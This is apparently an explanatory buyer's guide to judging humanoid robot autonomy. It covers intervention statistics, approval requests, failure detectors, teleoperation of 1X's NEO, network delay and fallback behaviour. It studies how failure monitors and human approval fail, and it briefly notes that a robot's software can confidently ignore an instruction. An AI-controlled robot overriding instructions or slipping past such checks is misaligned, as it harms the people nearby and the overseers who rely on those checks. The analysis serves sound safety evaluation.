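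| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | 9% |

A robot three times worse than the limit passes one time in five, and a robot exactly at the limit fails about a quarter of the time. The more poor robots a buyer tests, the more likely it is that one passes by chance, so buyers who test several models and keep the one that passes should be especially careful.

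Eide and Holt say their thresholds are proposals that have not been empirically validated. They also require monitoring to continue after the robot qualifies, and a robot that fails the conditions for keeping its level automatically drops one level. The 400 hours are therefore reasonable as an entry requirement, provided the site keeps counting and doesn't treat the limit as proven until around 1,200 clean hours. Requiring all 1,200 up front would mean paying someone to supervise 150 shifts.

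Another LEA threshold requires the robot to follow the fallback sequence correctly at least 98% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 149 fallbacks without an error. But the sequence ends with the robot waiting for a person, so completing it 149 times could require 149 interventions. This threshold is compatible with the one for the intervention rate only if most of those interventions don't count towards that rate.

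LEA counts only interventions "attributable to robot behaviour". If a resident leaves a chair in the corridor and the robot gets stuck behind it, the maker could blame the chair and leave the intervention out of the count, even though a robot working in a care home has to cope with chairs. It would be better to count every intervention and record the cause separately.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that often fail at real sites. Interventions may come in clusters, as when a loose cable stops the robot six times in one morning, and this makes the simple bounds unreliable. The software and the site must also stay the same, so hours recorded on an older version or before a corridor was refurbished don't automatically count. Three identical robots could collect 1,200 hours in a third of the time, but pooling their results would hide a faulty wrist on one of them.

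One factory trial shows how much it matters whether errors are counted per task or per hour. A robot called G2, from the maker PIABOT, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies. That puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 0.13% of tasks, which is excellent. But the trial lasted only one shift, so it cannot rule out an average of one error every two hours and forty minutes. It also doesn't show how the robot would perform on another day, with a new batch of parts and different sunlight.

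### Digit's hundred thousand totes

Agility's robot Digit has the best-known record of paid humanoid work. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's Georgia warehouse under an agreement that began in June 2024. Digit also stacks totes on the floor, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Digit humanoid passes 100000 tote milestone in live GXO implementation*.

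The total of 100,000 totes shows that Digit can repeat the job many times in a working warehouse, which a short demonstration couldn't show, but it doesn't measure how much of the job the robot does alone. Over the roughly 28 months to Agility's announcement in late October 2026, the average is about 120 totes a day, which one robot could handle in an hour at 30 seconds per tote. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility's October slides list three robots at the site, but neither Agility nor GXO has published the robots' working hours or hourly rate.

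Agility reports accuracy of about 98% "while on-task". If this means that Digit handled 98% of totes correctly, the other 2% would be about 2,000 totes. Someone presumably dealt with those, but the figure doesn't show who did or how long it took.

Crowe reports that Agility has logged more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, more than fifty times the 1,200 hours in the calculation above. A fleet exactly at LEA's limit would need about 160 interventions in that time. If Agility published the actual number of interventions for each site and software version, including remote help and restarts, buyers could judge Digit's autonomy far better than they can from the tote count.

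Even then, the record would cover only work behind barriers. Current Digits need barriers because they cannot yet detect humans, according to *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a market-research page from New Market Pitch. GXO plans to start using Digit at two more US warehouses in early 2027, beginning with the current Digit 4. Agility does not expect to make the barrier-free Digit 5 generally available until the end of that year.

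GXO's decision to expand is meaningful evidence because the company can see figures that outsiders can't. But a customer may have other reasons to expand, such as gaining experience before its competitors. Nexithon Technologies reports that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company's humanoids have not yet produced a return and that he expects one in a couple of years.

### Thirty homes and ten videos

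Figure ran a clearer test of Helix 2.5, its newest control model, in 30 homes that the robot had never seen, and reported the results in September 2026. Training the model first on video of people raised its success rate from 9% to 56%, according to *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a film and article by the explainer site Token Runner. For each task, Figure used the same fixed version of the model in every home. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure.

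Figure tested its own product, but the rule and the fixed version make the test more informative than a tote count. Figure also reported a 56% success rate, when it could have hidden the failures by choosing easier homes. Its rule on safety interventions doesn't cover every kind of help, so a buyer should also ask how Figure counted attempts in which a person helped for another reason, for example by putting a dropped sock back within reach.

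Most people will form their impression of a humanoid from a video. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner looked at ten videos from humanoid makers to see whether the maker stated, in the video or on its own page, that the robot was acting autonomously. Figure did so for all three of its videos. One from AgiBot had partial labels, five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTech had none, and Token Runner didn't check the last, from 1X. No maker stated when a person was steering. Ten videos are too few to rank the companies, and Unitree labels some of its other posts "Fully Autonomous".

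1X's home robot NEO shows why labels matter. When the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025, a person in another room was operating it with a VR headset. The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X's material labelled the two autonomous scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. Viewers who noticed the labels could tell which scenes were autonomous, but anyone who assumed that an unlabelled scene was autonomous would have been wrong.

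Even a truthfully labelled video doesn't show how reliable a robot is, because the maker chooses which take to publish. A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and the maker can publish only that one. A useful caption would therefore give the number of attempts, who was in control, the playback speed, the software version and whether the robot had practised in that room.

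## When should the robot ask for approval?

A robot may need a person to decide on an action even when it is within its operating conditions. When it requests approval, it waits for an authorised person to say yes or no before acting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this person's role the approver in its scale for software agents. Either the consequences of the action or the software's uncertainty about what to do can trigger a request.

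### Serious acts and unclear ones

A consequence rule makes the robot ask before certain acts, however sure its software is. The list should cover:

- acts that nobody can undo, such as shredding papers
- costly acts, such as placing an order or carrying a television
- intimate acts, such as undressing someone or opening a bedroom drawer
- acts outside the robot's permission, such as handing out medicine

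An uncertainty trigger makes the robot ask when its software cannot settle on one next step. The table shows how the two combine.

| | Software is sure | Software is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Small consequences | Clean plate, one plate cupboard: act | Clean plate, two plate cupboards: ask which |
| Serious consequences | Pile of paper, instruction to shred it: ask | Loose pills on the floor: leave them and ask |

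If uncertainty were the only trigger for asking, the robot would shred the paper without approval. High confidence means that the software rates one option as much more likely than the others, but it doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. The confidence can also be misplaced. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) warns that its failure detector can miss a robot that confidently ignores an instruction.

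With only a consequence rule, the robot would not ask about any action missing from the rule's list. Few people would think to list "put the bowl in the microwave", which is harmless unless there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. Listing every use of every appliance would catch that case, but the robot would then ask more questions than anyone would tolerate.

A consequence rule also works only if the robot recognises that the rule covers what it is about to do. "Ask before destroying an important document" fails when the robot doesn't notice a passport between two newspapers. "Ask before putting any paper in the shredder" is cruder but much safer, because the robot only has to recognise the shredder. It also suits a monolithic model, because a separate program can stop the hand when it gets near the shredder.

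### Measuring uncertainty step by step

A language model's confidence scores are a poor guide on their own, since a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model is right nine times out of ten. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores into a shortlist. The shortlist contains the right answer at a rate that the user chooses. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

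1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Before the robot goes to work, engineers run the first two steps on a set of calibration cases and mark the right option in each. The error score of a case is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
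4. The engineers sort the error scores from smallest to largest. With N cases and an error target of ε, the cutoff is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.33 to the metal bowl and 0.12 to a glass one. Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. If the confidences had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would have remained,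 and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, and whenever it does, the right option is on the shortlist.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has high error scores, which let more options onto the shortlist, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two answer letters. It still met the target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

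### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With an unlucky set of 99 cases, the true rate could be nearer 83%. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a stricter cutoff, chosen so that 99% of sets of that size would meet the target.

The 90% target also averages over situations. Suppose 95% of a robot's decisions concern dishes and 5% concern medicines. If the shortlist contains the right option in 92% of the dish cases and only 52% of the medicine cases, the robot still meets the target. The target treats every error alike, whether the robot picks the wrong mug or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Both are good reasons to keep a consequence rule alongside the target.

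The 90% guarantee no longer applies in a new home, because the new situations don't come from the same source as the calibration cases. The family may use different words, own different bowls and keep the medicines next to the sweets. The robot will still produce shortlists, but nothing in them will show that the guarantee has lapsed. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration cases with the user at home. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for jobs with several steps, which is feasible for a hospital but a lot to ask of a family.

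Even in familiar surroundings, the guarantee covers only the choice of step, not how well the robot carries it out. It assumes that the description of the scene is correct, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers truthfully. In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot with a target of 85% had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks.

The robot also asked for help in 67% of those trials. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of completing 75% of jobs. It completed 74%, against 38% without help, but asked at least once in 92% of jobs. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous instructions, and current language models would probably need less help, but no model can work out which bowl someone means if nothing in the room or the instruction makes it clear.

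### Failure detectors for learned movement

KnowNo needs a list of options, but a vision-language-action model produces only movements. Researchers have therefore built failure detectors that monitor the model while it works and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong, so the robot can stop and ask.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that turns the model's internal values into a failure score. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them kept out of training. On new simulated tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so a buyer can't learn from it how many failures the detector would catch or how often it would interrupt good work. The developers set the threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, which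 limits false alarms on tasks like those in the calibration set but doesn't limit missed failures. *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector tested on seven new simulated tasks after training on three, sets its threshold in a similar way.

The VLA-FAIL detector needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when the model's internal values stray far from those in its training data, or when successive movement plans contradict each other. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with two models, about 80 runs each. Their score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of failures caught), and a perfect score is 1. On a task with cups, the detector scored 0.93 with one model and 0.63 with the other. Part of the gap may come from how often each model failed, because precision rises when failures are common. Whatever the cause, a detector's result with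 one model is weak evidence that it will work with another. Seligmann and colleagues state that robots working around people cannot rely on the detector alone for safety.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of whether a robot can ask in time. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. The detector, VLA-TuG, is trained on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because the part after it only shows what failure looks like once it has happened. The test used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all thresholds that cause false alarms in at most 40% of successful runs.

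| Tasks | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 67–75% |
| Simulated, new | 39–48% |
| Real robot, familiar | 48% |
| Real robot, new | 26% |

Random alarms would score roughly 20% on this measure, so the detector did little better than chance on new tasks with a real robot, though it still beat the other methods. FailureSpot reached 20–45% on the new simulated tasks, but a competitor ran that comparison, so it is not neutral evidence.

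Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on false alarms and missed failures together. On familiar tasks, both limits held whenever the method found a threshold that could satisfy them. It found none in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the limits. A maker could learn from this result, before selling the robot, that the detector isn't good enough. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of the runs that had a threshold. An older method that always supplies a threshold stayed within its limit in at most 21% of runs.

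All these detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, but a robot can also do harm without failing, for example by smoothly delivering the wrong pills.

### The burden on the person who answers

Suppose a detector did recognise harm, and that it caught 90% of harmful actions but also raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and the robot asks for approval for 90 of them. It also asks for approval for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of the 5,085 requests, or about 1 in 57, concern a harmful action. A robot that performs 200 actions a day would ask about ten times a day, and a request would concern a harmful action once every five or six days.

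| Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Requests per 100,000 actions | Real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 1 in 57 |
| 99% | 5% | 5,094 | 1 in 51 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 590 | 1 in 7 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 140 | 2 in 3 |

Reducing false alarms helps the person far more than raising the catch rate, which makes little difference. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate first, and ask whether it is measured per action or per attempt at a whole task. The research papers measure it per attempt. If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate per action and the alarms are independent, it would interrupt 64% of harmless jobs that take 20 actions.

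Podolinsky and colleagues report a much better figure for VLA-TuG, with at least 58–71% of alarms being real on familiar tasks. But they allowed false alarms in 10% or more of successful runs. At that rate, the figure is possible only if at least one run in eight fails. In a home where failures are rare, the same detector would produce mostly false alarms.

Someone who has approved 56 harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it. Hospitals have the same problem with bedside monitors and call it alarm fatigue. A brochure can list human approval and a detector that catches 90% of harmful actions, but if a tired owner refuses only half of the harmful requests, the detector and owner together stop 45 of 100 harmful actions.

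Several changes should help, though they are supported more by arithmetic and common sense than by trials with humanoids. The robot can act without asking when a mistake would be easy to undo, such as putting a plate in the wrong cupboard. An owner can give standing permission for a narrow job, such as watering the balcony plants until September. One request can cover a whole plan, as long as the robot still asks separately about each act on the consequence list. The robot can also offer a choice, as KnowNo does, because nobody can answer "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" with a reflexive yes.

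The maker or the site can also measure how often staff approve requests they should refuse. The robot occasionally sends a test request that staff should refuse, for an action the software has already blocked. If staff approve 12 out of 20 test requests, their approval is a weak safeguard, and the site should cut the number of requests before adding any more.

### How much control people want at home

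People will read only so many requests, so it matters where they most want a say. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people online about this. Participants watched a video of a wheeled household robot and then considered four versions of it. One was fully autonomous, one learned chores from the user's demonstrations, one had a remote professional operator, and one moved only under the user's own remote control. Participants rated how much control each version would give them and ranked the four for a series of household tasks, six of which the researchers analysed.

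| Tasks | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | The autonomous robot or the one they had taught |
| Feeding the dog, playing a board game with an ill mother | Most often their own remote control, with opinions split on second place |
| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medicine after surgery | Their own remote control by a wide margin, with the autonomous robot last |

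People wanted more control over riskier tasks, which is what a rule based on consequences assumes. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped than when a person did.

Surprisingly, people felt about as little control over a robot run by a distant operator as over a fully autonomous one, unless they trusted the operator. On a five-point scale, the researchers' statistical model predicts a sense of control of 3.4 for a robot the user controls, 2.5 for one the user taught, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and about 1.4 for one with a distant operator. The last figure rises to 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. Teaching the robot in advance preserved much of the feeling of control, which suggests that a household could replace many requests for approval with a good set-up session.

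The study by Yang and colleagues is small. All participants were aged 18 to 34, and nearly all had some college education. They judged descriptions and had no robot at home. None of the four versions paused for approval, so the study shows where people want control, but not whether approval requests on a phone would give it to them. Some participants gave a lower rank to operating the robot remotely themselves because they doubted they could do it well. A yes-or-no question might be a better form of control for them.

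### Who may answer, and what silence means

Approval counts only if it comes from someone with authority over the act. The table is a reasonable starting point for a home or a care home, though local law may set stricter rules.

| Person | May approve | May not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Spending, disposal of their own things, access to rooms | Intimate or medical care of another adult |
| Child | Small choices, such as which toy to fetch | Anything on the consequence list |
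| Guest | Acts that affect only the guest, such as carrying their bag | Opening doors, drawers or the owner's post |
| Patient | Touch and privacy, with the right to refuse at any moment | Medicines, or lifts outside the care plan |
| Nurse | Care within the nurse's professional authority | Touch that a patient able to decide has refused |

Some acts need approval from two people. Before a robot helps a patient out of bed, the nurse has to confirm that the lift is in the care plan and the patient has to agree to it. Approval also cannot expand what the robot is permitted to do. Under LEA, clinical acts remain the acts of authorised health staff, and the robot is at most their instrument, as Eide and Holt put it. A resident who asks for insulin therefore cannot authorise the robot to give it by saying yes when the robot asks for approval.

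The robot therefore has to identify who is answering. It can accept any voice in the room for a question about mugs, but answers about anything on the consequence list should come through something a child or a television cannot imitate, such as a staff badge or an unlocked phone. The robot could also pass the question to the maker's remote staff, but that would involve the kind of stranger the survey participants distrusted.

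A good request fits on a phone screen, for example: "Shred these 14 sheets? The top one is an electricity bill from March. Shredding is permanent. Without an answer by 18:10, the papers stay on the desk." Together with a photo of the pile, this message shows the act, the object, the reason for asking and the result of doing nothing. If the robot asks because it is uncertain, the request should also show what may go wrong. VLA-TuG narrows a likely failure to three types, such as a missed grip, which would tell the person where to look. The robot should log each request and its answer.

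The robot should wait for an answer and never treat silence as a yes. Under LEA, a robot that skips the fallback sequence loses marks even if nothing goes wrong. Waiting can be dangerous, though, so the robot should ask while it is still safe to wait. For example, it should ask what to do with a pan of hot oil before picking it up. If the first person doesn't respond, it should ask a second.

An approval also needs an expiry time. If at six o'clock, with the kitchen empty, an owner lets the robot carry the pan, that approval doesn't cover carrying it at twenty past six, when a toddler is sitting on the floor.

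## What happens when a distant person takes over, or the connection fails?

In a remote takeover, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the robot's movements, whereas a robot that requests approval still controls its own. Takeover gives a person more control than any other kind of help, but a robot that relies on it can't get that help when the network connection drops. A buyer therefore has to ask about takeovers and connection failures together.

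1X's home robot NEO is the best case to study, because 1X sells the takeover as a feature. The robot's order page, *NEO*, offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode" for complex tasks that NEO doesn't know, in which an employee can "remotely supervise its actions". "Supervise" understates the employee's role, which is to steer the robot through a VR headset.

### What NEO does alone, and who has seen it

1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy". Oitzman's *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (2025) lists the first-day tasks as opening the door for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Road to VR's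 *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and SMARTmania reports that 1X will block cooking completely at first. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich has conceded that remote operators will do most of the work in the initial stage, so a family that wants its laundry folded can expect a person to do it through the robot.

At the end of November 2026, 1X's robot still had no confirmed delivery to a customer. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) had told people on the waiting list that 1X employees would test the first robots at home, and that some people on the list would get theirs that year and others later.

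There is therefore little independent evidence. In the Wall Street Journal's trial, with the operator in another room, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. These results reflect the abilities of the operator and the robot's body, not NEO's autonomy. Because the operator was so close, they also don't show how well NEO works over a long-distance connection.

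### A takeover from request to return

NEO's owner requests remote help by booking a session and choosing tasks from a list. This works for planned chores such as laundry, but not when the robot unexpectedly gets stuck holding a glass. Unless 1X also offers help at short notice, NEO needs its own fallback for problems between sessions.

**Consent.** Ynetnews' *NEO* describes time windows during which the owner lets operators take control. SMARTmania describes a second step, in which the owner lets the operator in by voice or phone when the session starts. This second step is important because a weekly window, such as Tuesdays from two to four, is a standing permission, and a babysitter or a sick child may be at home during one of the sessions. The owner can also end a session at any time, according to BGR, but a guest who dislikes being watched apparently has to ask the owner to do it.

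The owner needs to know that the remote operator works for 1X, and the robot should accept commands only from the session the owner approved. A sound procedure would show the operator's name or staff number on the owner's phone and issue a key that expires with the session. 1X's order page describes no such check. It also advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with the app and a VR device, so anyone who gets hold of an owner's unlocked phone might be able to walk a 30 kg machine around the house. Børnich admits that a security breach is always possible.

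The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at roughly adult eye height and can also hear what is happening there. An operator who joins in the middle of a job also needs information such as what the robot is holding, what it was trying to do and what has just failed.

1X promises to blur people in the remote operator's view. This protects their privacy, but it could hide a grimace or a hand raised to say stop, and it works only if the software detects the person. SMARTmania points out that it also leaves letters on the table readable.

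NEO's owners can mark no-go areas such as a bedroom. Oitzman and SMARTmania say the robot never enters these areas, while Ynetnews says they are off limits only when a person is controlling it remotely. A buyer should find out which is right, because if the robot never enters them, it can't clean a no-go bathroom even on its own. In either case, the remote operator may still be able to look in through an open door.

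**Transfer of control.** Only one party should control the robot at a time. Before the handover, the robot should reach a stable position and hold it while the operator lines up their hands with the robot's. Otherwise, the arms could jump to match the operator's pose. The robot's limits on speed and force should stay in place because the operator, like the robot's software, can misjudge distances.

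A remote operator should also have access only to what the job requires. An operator folding towels, for example, does not need access to the home's smart lock. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that 1X employees already use spare NEO heads to control televisions and other devices at home.

The rings around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected, to blue according to BGR. The rings also show the battery level and whether NEO is paying attention, so everyone in the house has to learn the colours. A spoken announcement would help visitors, who won't know the colours, and people in the next room, who can't see them. The light should also come on automatically whenever the robot accepts remote commands, because an intruder can leave it off if the operator's software has to switch it on.

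When the operator returns control to the robot, they may have moved the basket, opened a cupboard or left a shirt half folded. The robot has to look at the room again and check what is in its hands before it continues. It should then announce that the operator has gone, and log the time. 1X also uses the remote sessions to train NEO, which raises separate questions about the recordings.

So far, these are mostly marketing promises. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the $200 deposit buys a place on a waiting list, and product descriptions are not a warranty. The terms don't mention Expert Mode. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers visits to the website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras. Buyers will see the Terms of Sale when 1X invites them to order, and they have 14 days from the invitation to cancel and get the deposit back. They should check the contract for each of the seven steps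 in that time.

### AIR, which starts with the operator

NEO is supposed to work alone by default and call on a person for the rest. The factory robot AIR does the reverse and starts every job under an operator. Embodied AI needs recordings of the operator's work for training, but it also points out that this arrangement makes AIR productive from its first shift.

This arrangement is sensible for a factory, and in one way honest, because the buyer knows that a person is doing the work in the first weeks. The intervention rate means little during that time. The share of work cycles that the operator steers each week is more useful. If that share falls from 100% to 60% and stays there, the robot still depends on a remote operator for most of its work.

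AIR's body should make takeovers safer. Its motors sit in the torso, so the arms are light and give way on contact, which still helps if the operator makes a mistake or the connection drops. This is the company's own claim, though, and AIR won't have the CE marking, a maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules, until 2027 at the earliest. Embodied AI's announcement doesn't specify where the operators work, how many robots each one covers or what AIR does when it loses contact with them.

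### What a delay does to a walking robot

A remote operator always sees the past. The camera takes a picture, the software compresses it, the network carries it to the headset, and the operator's command then makes the return journey. Suppose the whole round trip takes 300 milliseconds. NEO walks at 1.4 m per second, so it covers

1.4 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.42 m

before a command based on the last picture arrives. That is enough to reach a toddler who was out of the way in the picture. The calculation also assumes an operator who reacts instantly. If the person needs half a second to notice the child and respond, the total rises to 0.8 seconds and 1.12 m, and the robot still has to slow down after that.

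The table applies the same sum to other speeds, including two top speeds from 1X's specifications.

| Movement | 100 ms | 300 ms | 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping, 0.3 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.09 m | 0.24 m |
| Walking, 1.4 m/s | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 1.12 m |
| Running, 6.2 m/s | 0.62 m | 1.86 m | 4.96 m |
| Hand at top speed, 8 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.4 m | 6.4 m |

A hand moving at top speed would travel 2.4 m before the operator could intervene. No arm is that long, so the swing would already be over. Remote supervision therefore can't make a fast movement safe, and software on the robot has to cap the speed and stop for obstacles, whoever is steering.

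Dividing the distance the household can tolerate by the delay gives a speed limit. If the robot may move at most 10 cm while the operator sees an outdated picture, a delay of 300 ms allows 0.33 m per second, and a delay of 800 ms allows only 0.125 m per second. This is one reason remote operation is slow. A good robot would measure the delay continuously and lower its speed limit as the delay grows. The buyer should ask for the longest delay the maker allows during a takeover, because an average of 100 ms can include delays of a full second.

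### How many robots can one operator serve?

An operator who moves a robot's hands by moving their own can control only one robot at a time, so one person can serve many robots only if each needs help rarely and briefly.

Paying remote operators could use up most of the income from renting out a home robot. 1X (2026) reports that customers reserved more than 10,000 NEOs in five days. If each robot needed an operator for half an hour a day, that would be 5,000 hours of steering a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Rental customers pay $499 a month. If an operator costs $30 an hour, an assumed figure, half an hour a day would cost about $450 a month, leaving very little to cover the robot itself. So 1X has strong reasons to limit Expert Mode or make NEO need it less. A buyer should ask how many hours of Expert Mode the price includes, and how long that allowance will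 last.

In a factory, the calls are shorter. Embodied AI reports 98% reliability for its earlier robot, a two-armed cell that handled cables. If a robot with that success rate did one job a minute, it would fail 1.2 times an hour. If each failure took an operator two minutes on average, the robot would need 2.4 minutes of help per working hour. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes that failures are random and independent, gives a less favorable picture than a salesperson might give by suggesting that one operator can look after 20 of these robots.

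| Robots per operator | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 34% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 69% | 3 minutes 30 seconds |

Doubling the number of robots from 10 to 20 more than triples the average wait. Whether that matters depends on what the robot does while it waits. A wait of three and a half minutes is annoying if the robot has put its load down, but dangerous if it is leaning over a patient.

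The table still makes the service look better than it is, because calls for help often have a common cause. A software fault, a new batch of parts or low sun through a window can stop all the robots at once. With 20 robots and one operator, the last robot would then wait 38 minutes for help.

### The night Waymo's cars all asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion.

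By Waymo's own account, published a few days later, its software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. But the software sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. A few such requests cause no trouble on an ordinary day, but that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

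The 7,000 crossings show that the software usually worked. Waymo's account omits the number of late answers and how long the cars waited for them, so readers can't use it to work out how many employees would have been enough.

Much of this also applies to humanoids. A safeguard that works for 100 robots can fail for 10,000 without anyone changing it, so the maker should test the help desk at full scale, with every robot in a district calling at once. The maker should also decide in advance which calls to answer first, so that a robot holding a person's arm gets help before one that can't find the laundry basket.

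Home robots could have more trouble than the cars did. Waymo's remote staff advise the car while its software does the driving, so each answer can be short, but steering a robot through a chore takes minutes. A power cut in a home also turns off the lights and the Wi-Fi router, so the robot has trouble seeing and may be unable to ask for help. Stopping is easier indoors because a robot sitting in a kitchen doesn't block emergency vehicles as a stopped car can, provided the robot can sit down without being told.

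### What still works without a network

What a robot can do offline depends on where its software runs. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only motion control, the layer that drives the motors, has to run on the robot. Choosing the next action can tolerate delay, so a maker could in theory run that step on its own or a supplier's remote servers. Most high-autonomy robots still do the computing on board.

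Task planning can tolerate some network delay. According to SMARTmania, the 1X World Model, which plans unfamiliar tasks for NEO by first generating a short video of them, needs about 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement. A network delay of 300 ms would add 2.5% to that time, but the same delay in the balance software could make the robot fall.

| Function | Where it runs | When the connection is lost |
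|---|---|---|
| Balance and motor control | Robot | Continues |
| Working out each movement | Usually the robot | Continues |
| Choosing the next action | Robot or cloud | Continues, or ends after the current action |
| Understanding speech | Robot or cloud | Continues, or the robot misses a spoken "stop" |
| Approval by phone | Phone and usually the maker's servers | The robot waits |
| Remote takeover | Operator's station | Ends at once |

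The row on speech is easy to overlook. If the robot relies on a server to interpret speech, shouting "stop" will do nothing during an outage, so the household needs a stop button that works without a network.

1X states that NEO's own computer handles safety-critical functions, perception, reasoning and decisions "without heavy cloud" computing. This suggests that NEO can keep its balance if the connection fails, but the wording allows for some cloud computing. SMARTmania reports that NEO occasionally sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task while working on its own. Some chores may therefore fail offline, and a buyer should ask which ones.

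Running everything on board has a drawback too, because the smaller models that fit on a robot tended to do worse in the ASIMOV safety tests. The maker should state which model takes over when the connection drops and test that model separately.

### Noticing that the connection is dead

A robot can detect a failed connection only by the absence of messages, and a short gap may be harmless. The operator's station therefore usually sends a heartbeat, a small message repeated at fixed intervals, for example every 100 ms. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, the timeout, the robot treats the connection as failed and starts its fallback.

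A shorter timeout detects a lost connection sooner but causes more false alarms. A robot walking at 1.4 m per second travels 0.7 m before a 500 ms timeout expires, and 0.28 m before a 200 ms timeout does. If heartbeats are sent every 100 ms and the network loses 1% of them at random, two in a row would go missing three or four times an hour, so a 200 ms timeout would make the robot unusable. Five in a row, enough to trigger the 500 ms timeout, would go missing about once in 280,000 hours. Real networks lose messages in bursts, for instance when the robot walks behind a fridge or switches from one Wi-Fi transmitter to another, so the maker has to measure the losses in real buildings.

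Three details decide whether a heartbeat is worth having:

- It has to come from the operator's controls. A heartbeat from the maker's server proves that the server is running, even if the operator has fainted. A grip that the operator must keep squeezed deals with this.
- It needs a time stamp. Heartbeats can arrive punctually every 100 ms and all be two seconds old, and without the stamp the robot would take a slow connection for a good one.
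- It has to run in both directions. Otherwise the operator may go on steering by a frozen picture.

### Finish, pause, sit or return

When the timer runs out, the robot must first drop the operator's last command. If that command was "walk forward", continuing to obey it could be dangerous. The robot's next action should depend on what it was doing.

| Response | When it suits | When it goes wrong |
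|---|---|---|
| Finish the current step | The plate is already above the counter | Only the operator knew how to finish |
| Pause | The connection will probably return within seconds | The robot is on two legs with a heavy load |
| Sit | The outage lasts, and the floor is clear | It is on the stairs or in the only doorway |
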